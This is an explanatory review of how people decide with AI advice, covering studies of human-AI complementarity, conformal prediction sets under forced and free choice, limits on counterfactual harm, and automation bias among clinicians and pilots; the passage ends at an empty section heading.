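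When people were more accurate than the AI, people and the AI together outperformed people alone by an average of 0.46 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.66). When the AI was more accurate, the two together did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone, but 0.74 better than people alone.

In one of the experiments, people classified photographs of birds. They were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI's advice, although the AI was right only 73% of the time. In another task with the same design, spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's advice, while the AI was right 73% of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This would explain both results, but they did not test it.

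If errors were independent, the break-even formula implies that people needed to accept good advice on birds about 1.6 times as readily as bad advice to break even. To gain nine percentage points, they must have accepted it at least 4.5 times as readily. Some participants also saw how accurate the AI was on that type of image, which could have helped them tell when to follow it.

In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) consider a person who is more accurate than the model and never departs from an answer both agree on. They prove that the two together are more accurate than either alone exactly when, in the cases where the person switches to the model's answer, the model is right more often than the person's original answers were. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, this is the break-even condition above without the assumption of independent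 errors.

Campagner and colleagues also counted how often clinicians changed right and wrong answers in seven studies. In each, clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's and then made a final decision. The clinicians were more accurate than the AI in three of the studies, and the combination beat both in those three. The acceptance rates below follow from the published counts:

| | Spinal X-rays | Ulcerative colitis videos | Colorectal lesion videos |
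|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 79% | 83% | 77% |
| AI alone | 78% | 80% | 73% |
| Clinicians with AI | 88% | 84% | 80% |
| Accepted good advice | 81% | 34% | 77% |
| Accepted bad advice | 10% | 22% | 36% |
| Ratio achieved | 8.1 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Ratio needed to break even | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

The clinicians were more accurate than the AI by only one to four percentage points, so they needed to be only slightly more likely to accept good advice than bad. Their ratios of 1.5 and 2.1 were enough, but the dermatologist would need a ratio of 3.9. If errors are independent, someone who is right 90% of the time would need a model that is right at least 86% of the time at a ratio of 1.5, or 81% at a ratio of 2.1, to avoid becoming less accurate.

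The X-ray study is an exception. Its ratio was high enough for clinicians to gain even from a much weaker model, but it involved only seven orthopaedists and 97 cases of disagreement. In all three studies, clinicians sometimes also changed an answer that the AI agreed with, which accounts for part of the change in accuracy. The colorectal study is one of Berger and colleagues' sources, so the two analyses are not fully independent.

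The review and the experiments with prediction sets are therefore compatible. People tend to make better decisions with a model that is slightly less accurate than they are, or whose mistakes they can recognise. Their decisions get worse when the model is much less accurate than they are on some kind of case and they don't know it, as happened with the distorted photographs. A pooled average can include both effects, and the results in the review varied far more between experiments than chance would explain.

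The average gain of 0.46 may also be inflated, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that researchers more readily publish studies in which AI improves on people alone. They found no such bias in comparisons with the better partner, human or AI, but when people are the better partner, that is the same as a comparison with people alone. Most of the experiments also gave people one suggested answer, and a list of candidates may be easier or harder to judge.

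### How often is the model the weaker partner?

Models are now more accurate than many of the people they might advise. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) reports a study of MAI-DxO, a system that coordinates several AI agents to question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

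For physicians like these, the main danger is rejecting good advice. If the system's errors were independent of the physicians' errors, it could correct a physician in 53% of the hard cases and mislead a physician in 6% of them. Its advice would raise accuracy even if physicians were eight times as likely to accept a bad suggestion as a good one.

The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), points out that the physicians in the comparison were all generalists, while specialists or teams would normally handle such cases. It adds that much of the system's accuracy comes from the underlying AI models. A clinic that builds prediction sets on its own small classifier therefore can't assume the same performance. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study was a simulation and did not establish what would happen to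 patients.

Even a model that is more accurate than its user on average can be less accurate in some cases. One reason is that the data can change. The model that Zhang and colleagues used was right on 82.5% of ordinary photographs, but its top answer was almost never right on the hardest distorted ones. A model's accuracy could fall in a similar but milder way when a hospital gets a new scanner or different patients. Hullman and colleagues observe that organisations often keep people in charge because people may adapt to such changes, and call for research on how well people notice changes that a model misses.

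A model can also be less accurate than its user on a rare group, even if it is more accurate overall. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time on every condition, while a model is right 90% of the time overall but only 60% of the time on one rare condition. If the doctor accepted the model's advice at the rates Berger and colleagues found, the doctor's accuracy would rise by about 4.5 percentage points overall but fall by more than two points on the rare condition. The doctor could see the overall improvement without noticing the loss. Cresswell and colleagues may have found the same pattern in the battery and bucket categories.

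In the third case, the user has information that the model lacks. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example of a formula that predicts whether someone will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows that this person has just broken a leg should ignore the formula, however accurate it usually is. A dermatologist may know that a mole has changed over the past month, while the model has only today's photograph.

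Hullman and colleagues show that even a perfectly calibrated model can mislead in this situation. Its probabilities are right on average across patients with the same model inputs, but the doctor can tell some of those patients apart. In the extreme case, the doctor's private information reveals the diagnosis and the model's input is useless, so following the model means ignoring everything the doctor knows. A prediction set's coverage rate has the same limit, because it doesn't account for what the doctor learned from the patient.

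Neither experiment with prediction sets tested this, because the participants had no private information about the cases. In the object task they had less information than the model, since they saw each photograph only briefly. A doctor who has examined the patient may have better reasons to reject a prediction set than the volunteers did.

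## What happens when the user must choose from the set?

Under forced choice, users must pick their answer from the prediction set. They no longer have to decide when to follow the model and when to overrule it, which is the decision people find hardest.

In *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (2022), Straitouri, Wang and colleagues proposed requiring users to choose from the prediction set. They argued that a system should work even if people don't know when to trust the model, because nobody had found a reliable way to stop them from misplacing that trust. The designer only has to choose the threshold for including a label in the set. A stricter threshold makes the sets shorter and easier to choose from, but they omit the true label more often.

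The design also has a safe fallback, because a threshold loose enough to list every label leaves people exactly as accurate as they were alone. A designer who measures accuracy at every threshold and picks the best one should therefore not lower accuracy on average. In simulations by Straitouri and colleagues, experts did not lose accuracy even when the classifier was very inaccurate.

### Forced and free choice compared

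Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez compared forced choice with free choice among 2,751 people recruited online, who gave 194,407 answers about 1,200 photographs. Each photograph showed one of 16 things, such as a bear, a clock or a truck, under heavy visual noise. Under forced choice, participants saw only the labels in the prediction set. Under free choice, they also saw an "Other" option, which let them pick a label outside the set. People working alone were right 76.0% of the time, and the classifier's top answer was right 84.8% of the time.

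The researchers collected answers for every set a threshold could produce, so they could compare the two designs at each threshold. Forced choice gave higher accuracy at every threshold that worked well. The difference disappeared only at very strict thresholds, where many sets were empty and both designs let people choose from all 16 labels.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez explain the result by counting two kinds of answer under free choice. People seldom gave a right label that the set omitted. They more often gave a wrong label when the set contained the right one. This only partly explains the result, because some of those wrong labels were also in the set, and forced choice would not have prevented them. The accuracy comparison doesn't depend on this explanation.

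The study's conditions favored forced choice. The classifier was almost nine percentage points more accurate than the participants, who had no information about the photographs that the classifier lacked. Free choice might suit a doctor who is more accurate than the model or has information about the patient that the model lacks.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) simulated a person who must choose from the set and who confuses the 16 labels as often as real participants did. On photographs with the same amount of noise, conformal sets raised the simulated person's accuracy from 77.1% to 91.9%, while the classifier alone reached 85.7%. The paper used the same photographs to choose the threshold and to measure accuracy, so 91.9% is probably a little too high.

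### How to find the best threshold

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez used 120 calibration photographs, which allow only 120 different thresholds. Finding the best one is a "bandit problem", the kind a gambler faces when playing slot machines to learn which pays best. A standard method, successive elimination, tries each remaining threshold in turn and tracks its average accuracy and margin of error. It drops a threshold once the top of its error range falls below the bottom of another's.

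Trying 120 thresholds one at a time takes many answers, so the researchers assumed that removing wrong labels from a set never turns a person's right answer into a wrong one (counterfactual monotonicity). Suppose someone sees the set from the middle threshold and picks the right label. They would also have been right with any smaller set that contained that label, and wrong with any that omitted it, because they must choose from the set. If they pick a wrong label when the right one is in the set, they would also have been wrong with every larger set. If the set omits the right label, every smaller set omits it too, so they would be wrong with those as well.

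One answer therefore settles at least half of the thresholds, and about seven answers can replace 120. Such a search is usually measured by its regret, the number of right answers lost by not using the best threshold from the start. With m thresholds and a planned total of T answers, the bound on expected regret after t answers falls from the order of √(t × m × log T) to √(t × log m × log T).

The search found a better threshold than the 2022 method, which relied on a formula for how people choose. To test how much the search depended on the assumption, the researchers took the answers people gave when the set contained the true label and shuffled which ones counted as right. Even when they did this for every photograph, one version of the search found a threshold that gave accuracy only 3.8% below the best.

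### What the average hides

All users usually get the same threshold. But as the earlier example showed, an expert who is right 95% of the time drops to 90% at best when forced to choose from sets with 90% coverage. Suppose a clinic has one expert like this and nine trainees who are right 70% of the time. If the sets raise the trainees to 85% and the expert drops to 90%, the clinic's average rises from 72.5% to 85.5%. A search for the threshold with the highest average accuracy could easily select this one, even though it makes the expert less accurate. The clinic could give the expert a looser threshold, but it would need enough of the expert's own answers to choose one.

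Patients can lose in the same way even when their doctor gains. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, count a harm whenever someone who was right alone would have been wrong with the system. For a case with features x and true label y, let ŷ be the person's answer alone, and let Ŷ_λ be the answer they would have given with sets made at threshold λ. Counterfactual harm is

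h_λ(x, y, ŷ) = E[max{0, 1(ŷ = y) − 1(Ŷ_λ = y)}].

Here 1(·) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. E averages over the answers the person might have given with the set, conditional on their answer without it. The result can be above zero only if the person was right without the set. Averaging it over all cases gives the harm rate, H(λ). As before, λ is the highest score a label can have and still enter the set, but here the model's top label always enters. At λ = 1, the set contains every label.

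The difficulty is that nobody can observe both answers, because the same person can't meet the same case afresh twice. Counterfactual monotonicity solves this. If it holds, a person who was right alone stays right whenever the set contains the true label, so all the harm comes from sets that omit it:

H(λ) = P(Ŷ = Y and Y ∉ C_λ(X)),

where Ŷ is the answer alone. A hospital could estimate this from its doctors' unaided diagnoses of past cases without showing anyone a prediction set. (Other definitions exist. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), which studies systems that refine a list drawn up by the person, measures harm by the quality of the refined list.)

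Suppose a doctor who is right 77% of the time gets sets with 95% coverage for 1,000 patients:

| | Set contains the true diagnosis | Set omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right alone | 740 | 30 |
| Doctor wrong alone | 210 | 20 |

The harm rate is 30 in 1,000, or 3%. If the sets lead the doctor to the right answer for half of the 210, that adds 105 correct diagnoses. Thirty patients get a wrong diagnosis that they would have avoided without the sets, so accuracy rises from 77% to 84.5%. For the expert who is right 95% of the time and uses sets with 90% coverage, the harm rate by the same formula is 9.5% if the expert and the sets make errors independently.

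The assumption could fail because the doctor also learns from a short list which diagnoses the model rated as likely. A doctor who recognised a basal cell carcinoma might see squamous cell carcinoma listed too, doubt the first diagnosis and switch. The formula would not count this as harm because the correct diagnosis was on the list.

### An assumption that can be tested

Straitouri and colleagues also use a weaker assumption, interventional monotonicity. It requires only that, for each case, removing wrong labels from a set doesn't lower the share of people who answer correctly. Researchers can test this by showing different sets to different people. Among the 2,751 participants, accuracy was higher with smaller sets, as long as the photographs were not too easy. But each pairing of photograph and set had only about ten answers, so the researchers had to test groups of similar photographs,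 even though the assumption applies to each photograph individually.

The weaker assumption allows some people to go from right to wrong with the set, provided that at least as many go from wrong to right. In the table, up to 210 answers could still be wrong when the set contains the true diagnosis, and all 210 could be cases the doctor would have got right alone. The harm rate could therefore be anything from 3% to 24%. In general, the upper bound is the lower bound plus the share of cases in which the person was wrong alone and the set contained the true label.

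This bound is too wide to be of much use. With one classifier, Straitouri and colleagues found that it was about 23% at every threshold, including λ = 1, where the set contains all 16 labels and so doesn't restrict the user's choice. The true harm there is zero, but the formula gives the error rate of people working without a set.

A trial with the sets on past cases would narrow the range, because harm occurs only when the user gives a wrong answer with the system. If the doctor in the example gave 105 wrong answers from sets that contained the true diagnosis, harm could not exceed 135 in 1,000 (30 plus 105), or 13.5%, which is still far above 3%.

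### Setting a limit on harm

To keep harm below a chosen rate, Straitouri and colleagues adapt a method from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*. Conformal risk control limits the average of any bounded loss that never rises as the sets grow. With n calibration cases and a limit of α, it picks the smallest λ for which

n/(n+1) × (average loss at λ) + B/(n+1) ≤ α,

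where B is the largest possible loss. The added term allows for the chance that the next case brings the worst loss possible. If that case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, its expected loss is at most α. With a loss of 1 for every omitted true label, this becomes ordinary conformal prediction.

The loss for harm is 1 only if the set omits the true label and the person's unaided answer was right. Suppose a hospital has 999 past cases, each with a confirmed diagnosis and a doctor's unaided answer, and wants to keep harm to 1%. The number of harmed cases plus one can be at most 10, so the hospital can accept up to nine harmed cases. The threshold in the example would produce about 30, so the hospital has to loosen it and give its doctors longer lists. With fewer than 99 past cases, no threshold passes this test, and the method lists every label.

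A 1% limit on harm is less demanding than 99% coverage, because it excludes omissions in cases the doctor would have got wrong anyway. But the limit applies only to the average, so all nine harmed patients could have the same rare disease. Straitouri and colleagues warn that controlling the average could leave large differences in harm between demographic groups.

The guarantee fails if the loss can rise as the sets grow. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the average loss can then come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever limit the designer sets. The upper bound on harm has this problem because one of its two parts falls as the threshold λ increases, while the other rises. Straitouri and colleagues avoid the problem by splitting the limit between the parts, which gives a lowest and a highest permitted λ. But if the bound is 23% at every threshold, no threshold can meet a 1% limit.

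Even with newer methods, a promise of at most 1% harm for these photographs would still depend on the assumption that nobody can test. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the guarantee to losses that both rise and fall, as long as small changes in the data have little effect on the chosen threshold. Its method can control the bound more directly but can't make it smaller.

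### How much accuracy a limit costs

Straitouri and colleagues tested their method on the noisy photographs, using unaided answers from 145 people and a simulation of how those people would choose from sets. Without sets, the simulated people were right 77.1% of the time. The five classifiers' accuracy ranged from 69.1% to 84.6%, and three were less accurate than the simulated people.

With all five classifiers, every threshold that removed any labels caused some harm. The thresholds that gave the highest accuracy broke the 1% limit, so a designer who kept to that limit would have to accept lower accuracy. Answers from real users of the sets, available for the strongest classifier, showed the same trade-off, although the accuracies differed somewhat from the simulated ones.

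The trade-off was minimal on clearer photographs, which people alone labelled correctly 86% or 90% of the time. When images have little noise, a designer may be able to limit harm with almost no downside. With small calibration sets, the method often rejected thresholds that met the harm limit. Larger calibration sets reduced this problem.

A designer who cares only about average accuracy can do far more harm than this. In an example from De Toni and colleagues, a patient has a 40% chance of having disease A, 35% of B and 25% of C. A doctor choosing from all three recognises A in 33% of the patients who have it and B and C in 60%, and never confuses B with C. Out of 1,000 such patients, the doctor diagnoses 492 correctly. If the system offers only B and C, the doctor correctly diagnoses all 600 patients with those diseases and none of the 400 with A. No other set produces more correct diagnoses.

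But the 400 patients with A, the most common disease, all get a wrong diagnosis. Without the set, the doctor would have diagnosed 132 of them correctly, so the harm rate is 13.2%. A program that searches all possible sets for the best one would build this set, but conformal prediction with an accurate classifier would not, because it adds labels from the most likely downwards. De Toni and colleagues proved that finding the best sets is computationally intractable in general, and proposed a fast approximate search. On the noisy photographs, the search raised simulated accuracy only from 91.9% to 92.5%, a small gain for losing the protection of adding the most likely labels first.

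The harm rate also counts every mistake equally. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026), which studies clinical actions, tests each candidate policy for severe errors as well as coverage, and reports results for subgroups.

### Restricting a series of decisions

*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) applied forced choice to a game in which each move affects the next. Players tried to contain a wildfire on a map of 100 tiles by putting out one burning tile per turn. An AI agent scored the burning tiles, and the system let players choose only from those that scored close enough to the best.

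1,600 people played 16,000 games with different amounts of freedom. Their score was roughly minus the number of tiles lost. At the best setting, players scored 29.65% better than people who could choose any burning tile and 2.31% better than the AI agent. The agent alone far outscored unaided players, so most of the improvement came from steering people towards the moves it rated highest. The players' own judgment added the remaining 2.31%, which may be slightly inflated because the researchers picked the best of several dozen settings.

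These average scores don't measure how often the system blocked a move that would have saved more trees. Harm is also harder to define in a game like this, because one blocked move changes every later position.

### The patient whose doctor was right

In the earlier example with 1,000 patients, the system helps 105 and harms 30. Before the doctor has examined anyone, a patient picked at random has an 84.5% chance of a correct diagnosis with the system and a 77% chance without it, so the patient would have good reason to accept it. Doctors prescribe drugs with rare but serious side effects on similar grounds.

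The argument is weaker once the doctor has recognised the disease. That patient's chances then differ from the average, and having to choose from the set stops the doctor from using what they know. Straitouri and colleagues start from the principle "first, do no harm", which on a strict reading means that a gain for one patient doesn't make up for an avoidable loss to another.

The strength of this objection depends on how good the doctor is. In the example, the doctor's answer is outside the set in 30 cases where it is right and in as many as 230 where it is wrong, so an excluded answer could be right as little as 12% of the time. For the 95% expert with 90% coverage, an excluded answer is right at least 65% of the time, so blocking it would usually mean blocking the correct answer.

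Forcing users to choose from the set also makes it less clear who is responsible for a mistake. A doctor normally answers for the diagnosis they sign, but this system could make them sign one they believe is wrong. They could fairly say that whoever set the threshold was responsible for the decision. Experiments with photographs and games can't show how doctors, patients or courts would respond, since the volunteers' mistakes hurt nobody.

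In the 2022 paper, Straitouri and colleagues compare their design to systems that restrict what pilots can do in normal flight, and add that experts may still need a way to switch it off in extreme circumstances. An off switch would make doctors responsible for the decision again, but they would also have to judge when to overrule the set, which forced choice was meant to spare them. The system might keep most of its benefit if doctors used the switch only when they were nearly certain the set was wrong, but using it every time they disagreed would amount to free choice, which gave lower accuracy in the photograph study.

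## What do studies of automation bias suggest about prediction sets?

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid's wrong advice, or to miss what the aid doesn't flag. It could affect people using prediction sets even in a free-choice system, because a doctor who is allowed to answer outside the set may never think to. Psychologists have studied the bias since the 1990s, first in cockpits and later in hospitals. Nearly all their experiments used single recommendations or alerts, so applying their findings to prediction sets means reasoning by analogy.

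### Following wrong advice and missing what the aid missed

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, describe the bias as using automated cues as a shortcut instead of searching carefully for information. It can lead to errors of commission, in which people follow an aid's wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the aid didn't point it out.

In *Automation*, a report for NASA from the late 1990s, Skitka measured both kinds of error in a simple flight simulator. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map for events that required a button press. Half of them had a computer aid that announced events and recommended a response. Out of 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the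 gauges and map were always right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it, and followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. The aid still raised the average score from 83.7 to 88.7 correct responses out of 100. Skitka's averages imply that students with the aid gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and lost about six on the other 12. Unaided students made almost no mistakes on those 12 events, so the aid caused errors that students would rarely have made alone.

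Professional pilots make these errors too. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights in which the warning system falsely reported an engine fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down an engine, although they had five other indicators of fire to check. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

With a prediction set, an error of commission would be choosing a wrong label because it is in the set, and an error of omission would be failing to consider the right label because it is missing. One case can involve both errors. If a set lists two harmless skin conditions but the patient has melanoma, a dermatologist who picks one of the two has followed wrong advice and missed the cancer.

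An omission may be harder to notice in a prediction set than in a warning system. Pilots can at least learn that the absence of a warning doesn't prove that nothing is wrong. But a set that omits the right diagnosis still lists plausible ones, so it looks the same as a set that includes the right one.

### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

In 2023, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category:

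| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made little difference when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, very experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as inexperienced ones, but they still misread over half of the mammograms.

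These gaps don't measure how much worse the radiologists did than they would have alone, because every mammogram came with a suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, also cautions against applying the figures directly to practice, since the AI was simulated. Wrong suggestions made up 30% of the main set, and users in a real clinic might soon stop trusting a system that made so many errors.

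*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a smaller study, had nine readers look for bulging blood vessels in 20 brain scans, with and without AI. On scans where the AI flagged a harmless feature, the share of "unremarkable" ratings fell from 63% without AI to 23% with it among inexperienced readers, and from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers. It stayed at 63% among very experienced readers. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, but the pattern again suggests that experts are better at resisting a wrong suggestion.

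Experience gave less protection against errors of omission. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten British breast-screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with prompts from a commercial system. For the 14 cancers that the system missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

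On 14 normal mammograms that the AI had wrongly flagged, readers correctly cleared a median of 39% with the prompts, up from 21% without them, whereas automation bias would be expected to lower that figure. The readers therefore became less likely to report cancer on both kinds of case. Some of the drop in detection could come from readers becoming more reluctant to recall patients in general, especially as they all did the unaided round first. But the drop was larger where the AI had missed a cancer, which suggests that the missing prompts also contributed.

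Prediction sets with 90% coverage omit the true diagnosis for 100 of 1,000 patients. If a missing label had the same effect as a missing prompt, doctors would, by a rough calculation, correctly diagnose 39 of those 100 instead of 71. The sets would have to add at least 32 correct diagnoses among the other 900 patients to make up for the loss.

### Erroneous advice from language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers critically. They had 75 minutes to work through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group's recommendations contained no errors, while the other's contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

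Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those whose recommendations included errors. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time in the error-free group and 76.1% in the other. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in each group chose to consult the model.

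The trial shows that trained physicians do worse with bad AI advice than with good advice, even when they can ignore it. It had no group without AI, however, so part of the difference could come from losing three helpful recommendations. It doesn't establish how many correct diagnoses the physicians abandoned.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) provides more evidence about abandoned answers, because the researchers recorded what people believed before getting advice. In the third of four preregistered experiments, 420 students answered 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability. An AI assistant then advised them on five of the questions. On the first four, it argued either for the right answer every time or for the wrong one every time. For the fifth, the researchers chose a question that the student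 had answered correctly with about 95% confidence, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer.

Some students had a conversation with the assistant, while others saw only one line naming the supposedly correct answer. Half learned the true answer after each question. The table shows how many gave up their right answer to the final question:

| Type of advice | Earlier advice all right | Earlier advice all wrong |
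|---|---|---|
| Conversation, true answers revealed | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, true answers not revealed | 38% | 48% |
| One line, true answers revealed | 25% | 6% |
| One line, true answers not revealed | 19% | 16% |

Students who learned the true answers became less willing to follow an assistant that had misled them. Without that feedback, the assistant's record made no significant difference to students' willingness to follow it. Doctors often don't get such prompt feedback.

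The conversations are an extreme test because the researchers told the model to be as persuasive as possible and let it invent facts. A prediction set contains no arguments, so the one-line advice is a better comparison. That advice persuaded far fewer people, but a wrong answer with no explanation still changed the minds of 16% to 19% of confident students who had no feedback. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 3% would have switched by chance.

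### Why people defer, and what a list changes

The simplest explanation is that people were saving effort. To test this, Skitka described emergencies to people in which a computer and a set of gauges disagreed, and told them how reliable each was. When people were shown both sources together, they had no general preference for the computer and tended to follow the more reliable one. This suggests that students in the simulator followed wrong instructions mainly because they hadn't checked the gauges, not because they had checked them and trusted the computer more.

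A prediction set with several labels could weaken automation bias, because a dermatologist who sees three conditions has to look at the lesion again to choose between them. But this extra work covers only the listed conditions, and comparing them carefully may feel like a thorough examination even when all three are wrong. A set with one label requires no comparison, so it works much like an ordinary recommendation.

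People also defer because they think the computer knows better or has taken over part of their responsibility. In the simulator, students who felt that the aid let them offload responsibility made more omission and commission errors. Skitka ran another experiment with 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs, and found no significant difference in either error. Teaching students about the two errors reduced commission errors, from an average of 3.84 wrong instructions followed to 2.59, but did not reduce omission errors.

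Choosing from a list leaves a person with more responsibility than accepting a single answer. A list also shows that the model is unsure, which should make people less deferential. In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, Dratsch similarly suggests that an AI system could show the probability of each output. However, a set conveys doubt only about which of its labels is right, not about the labels it leaves out, and a coverage figure of 95% may make the list look complete. A set could therefore reduce deference to the model's top answer while increasing the risk that people miss a correct label outside the set.

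People sometimes follow an AI's suggestion because it helps them see something they had missed. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* recorded why trainee radiologists changed their ratings after seeing an AI's output. The reasons split fairly evenly among noticing an overlooked finding, trusting the AI over their first judgment, and other or unclear reasons. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI. A label in a prediction set could likewise remind a doctor of a disease worth checking, or reassure them enough that they don't look again.

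Another explanation is anchoring, in which the first answer people see pulls their judgment towards it. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which physicians and lay people deferred more to an AI's recommendation if they saw it before making their own judgment. The effect was particularly strong among physicians when the recommendation came with an explanation from a language model. A prediction set gives people several starting points, so it may pull them less towards any one label. But seeing the set first could still limit the answers they consider. Designs that have people make their own judgment before seeing the set address anchoring directly.

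Heavy workloads may make automation bias worse. The students in the simulator had to track a moving target throughout, which left less attention for checking gauges. In an editorial quoted in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, Rohan Khera and colleagues expect time pressure to compound errors from automation bias. A prediction set could add to the workload. In the British mammography study, the median reading time was 25 seconds for cases with no visible prompts and 34 seconds for those with four or more, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Cases with more prompts may also have been harder, so the prompts may not explain the whole difference.

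A good track record gives people a sensible reason to trust an aid, but it can also make them less watchful for its next mistake. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants learned the right answer after each question. On the first question, before the adviser had any record, they followed an AI adviser in 83% of disagreements and a human adviser in 50%. By the final question, the rate was 90% for AI advisers that had always been right and 55% for those that had been right half the time.

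Users could find prediction sets especially persuasive because long runs without an error are more likely than with single answers. Suppose a model's top answer is right 70% of the time and its sets have 95% coverage. If errors are independent from case to case, the top answer has about a 3% chance of being right ten times in a row, while ten sets in a row have about a 60% chance of all containing the correct answer. Dratsch and colleagues used ten correct suggestions to build trust before introducing errors, and many users of prediction sets would see a similar run by chance.

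### Several pieces of advice at once

*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) provides the closest evidence on multiple suggestions. In its experiments, 348 people made yes-or-no predictions, such as whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year or whether a defendant would reoffend. They gave an initial answer, read advice from one, three or five AIs, and then gave a final answer. Each AI was a separate decision tree, a model that reaches its answer through a series of simple tests. Tsuchiya and Baba chose trees that were each right on exactly 70% of the test cases, and added a short explanation to every prediction.

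People were more accurate with advice from three AIs than from one, but having five did not improve their accuracy further. If the AIs, which were decision trees, had made independent mistakes, the majority answer would have been right about 78% of the time with three and 84% with five. But trees trained on the same data share many mistakes, so each extra adviser adds less new information than an independent one would.

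When the AIs mostly agreed, people relied on them too much. One AI disagreeing with the rest reduced the pressure to conform, but wide disagreement confused people and made them worse at judging when to follow the advice.

A one-label set resembles unanimous advice, a set of two or three labels resembles advice with some dissent, and a set of dozens resembles wide disagreement. Sets of two or three labels might therefore protect best against deference. People did best with one-label sets in the experiments, so this isn't a reason to add labels to them. But when a one-label set is wrong, nothing on the screen prompts the user to look further.

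The comparison is also loose because a panel of advisers shows how many support each answer and why, while a prediction set usually shows neither. Tsuchiya and Baba also used questions with only two possible answers, so participants could not overlook an unlisted one. Their study therefore provides some evidence about errors of commission with a set, but none about errors of omission.

### Ignoring good advice

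People also reject advice that would have corrected them. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with or without a language model. Both groups could use conventional resources. The median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

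Physicians with access to the model therefore got little of its potential benefit. They may have disregarded good answers or asked poor questions. The researchers wrote the instructions for the model when it worked alone, whereas the physicians had to write their own.

The one-line advice used by Jones and colleagues is cleaner evidence because nobody had to ask for it. On earlier questions that students had confidently answered wrongly, an assistant that was always right changed their minds only about 30% of the time, and this rate did not rise as they saw the assistant proved right. Some of the radiologists in the mammography experiment also did not follow good advice, choosing the wrong category for about a fifth of the mammograms even though the right one was on the screen. At the rates in the table, inexperienced radiologists would have graded about 62% of the 40 main mammograms correctly,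 while copying every suggestion would have got 70% right.

When a model is more accurate than its user, as with Microsoft's diagnostic system, the main danger is that the user will reject good advice. Suppose a doctor is right 60% of the time and a model 85%, with independent errors. In 1,000 cases, the model would be right in 340 that the doctor got wrong, and wrong in 90 that the doctor got right. At the acceptance rates that Berger and colleagues found, the doctor would accept 34% of the corrections, leaving 224 mistakes in place, and would make only 18 new mistakes by following bad advice. A campaign against automation bias would probably lower this doctor's accuracy if it made them more sceptical of all advice.

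Prediction sets could make this problem better or worse. Someone who won't accept a single contradictory answer might be more open to a short list that leaves them to choose. But a list may contain both the right answer and the person's wrong one. A doctor who suspects pneumonia and sees "pneumonia, pulmonary embolism" may take the list as confirmation, whereas the single answer "pulmonary embolism" would have challenged the first diagnosis. This error cannot show up in adoption rates, because both answers are on the list.

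### What months of use might change

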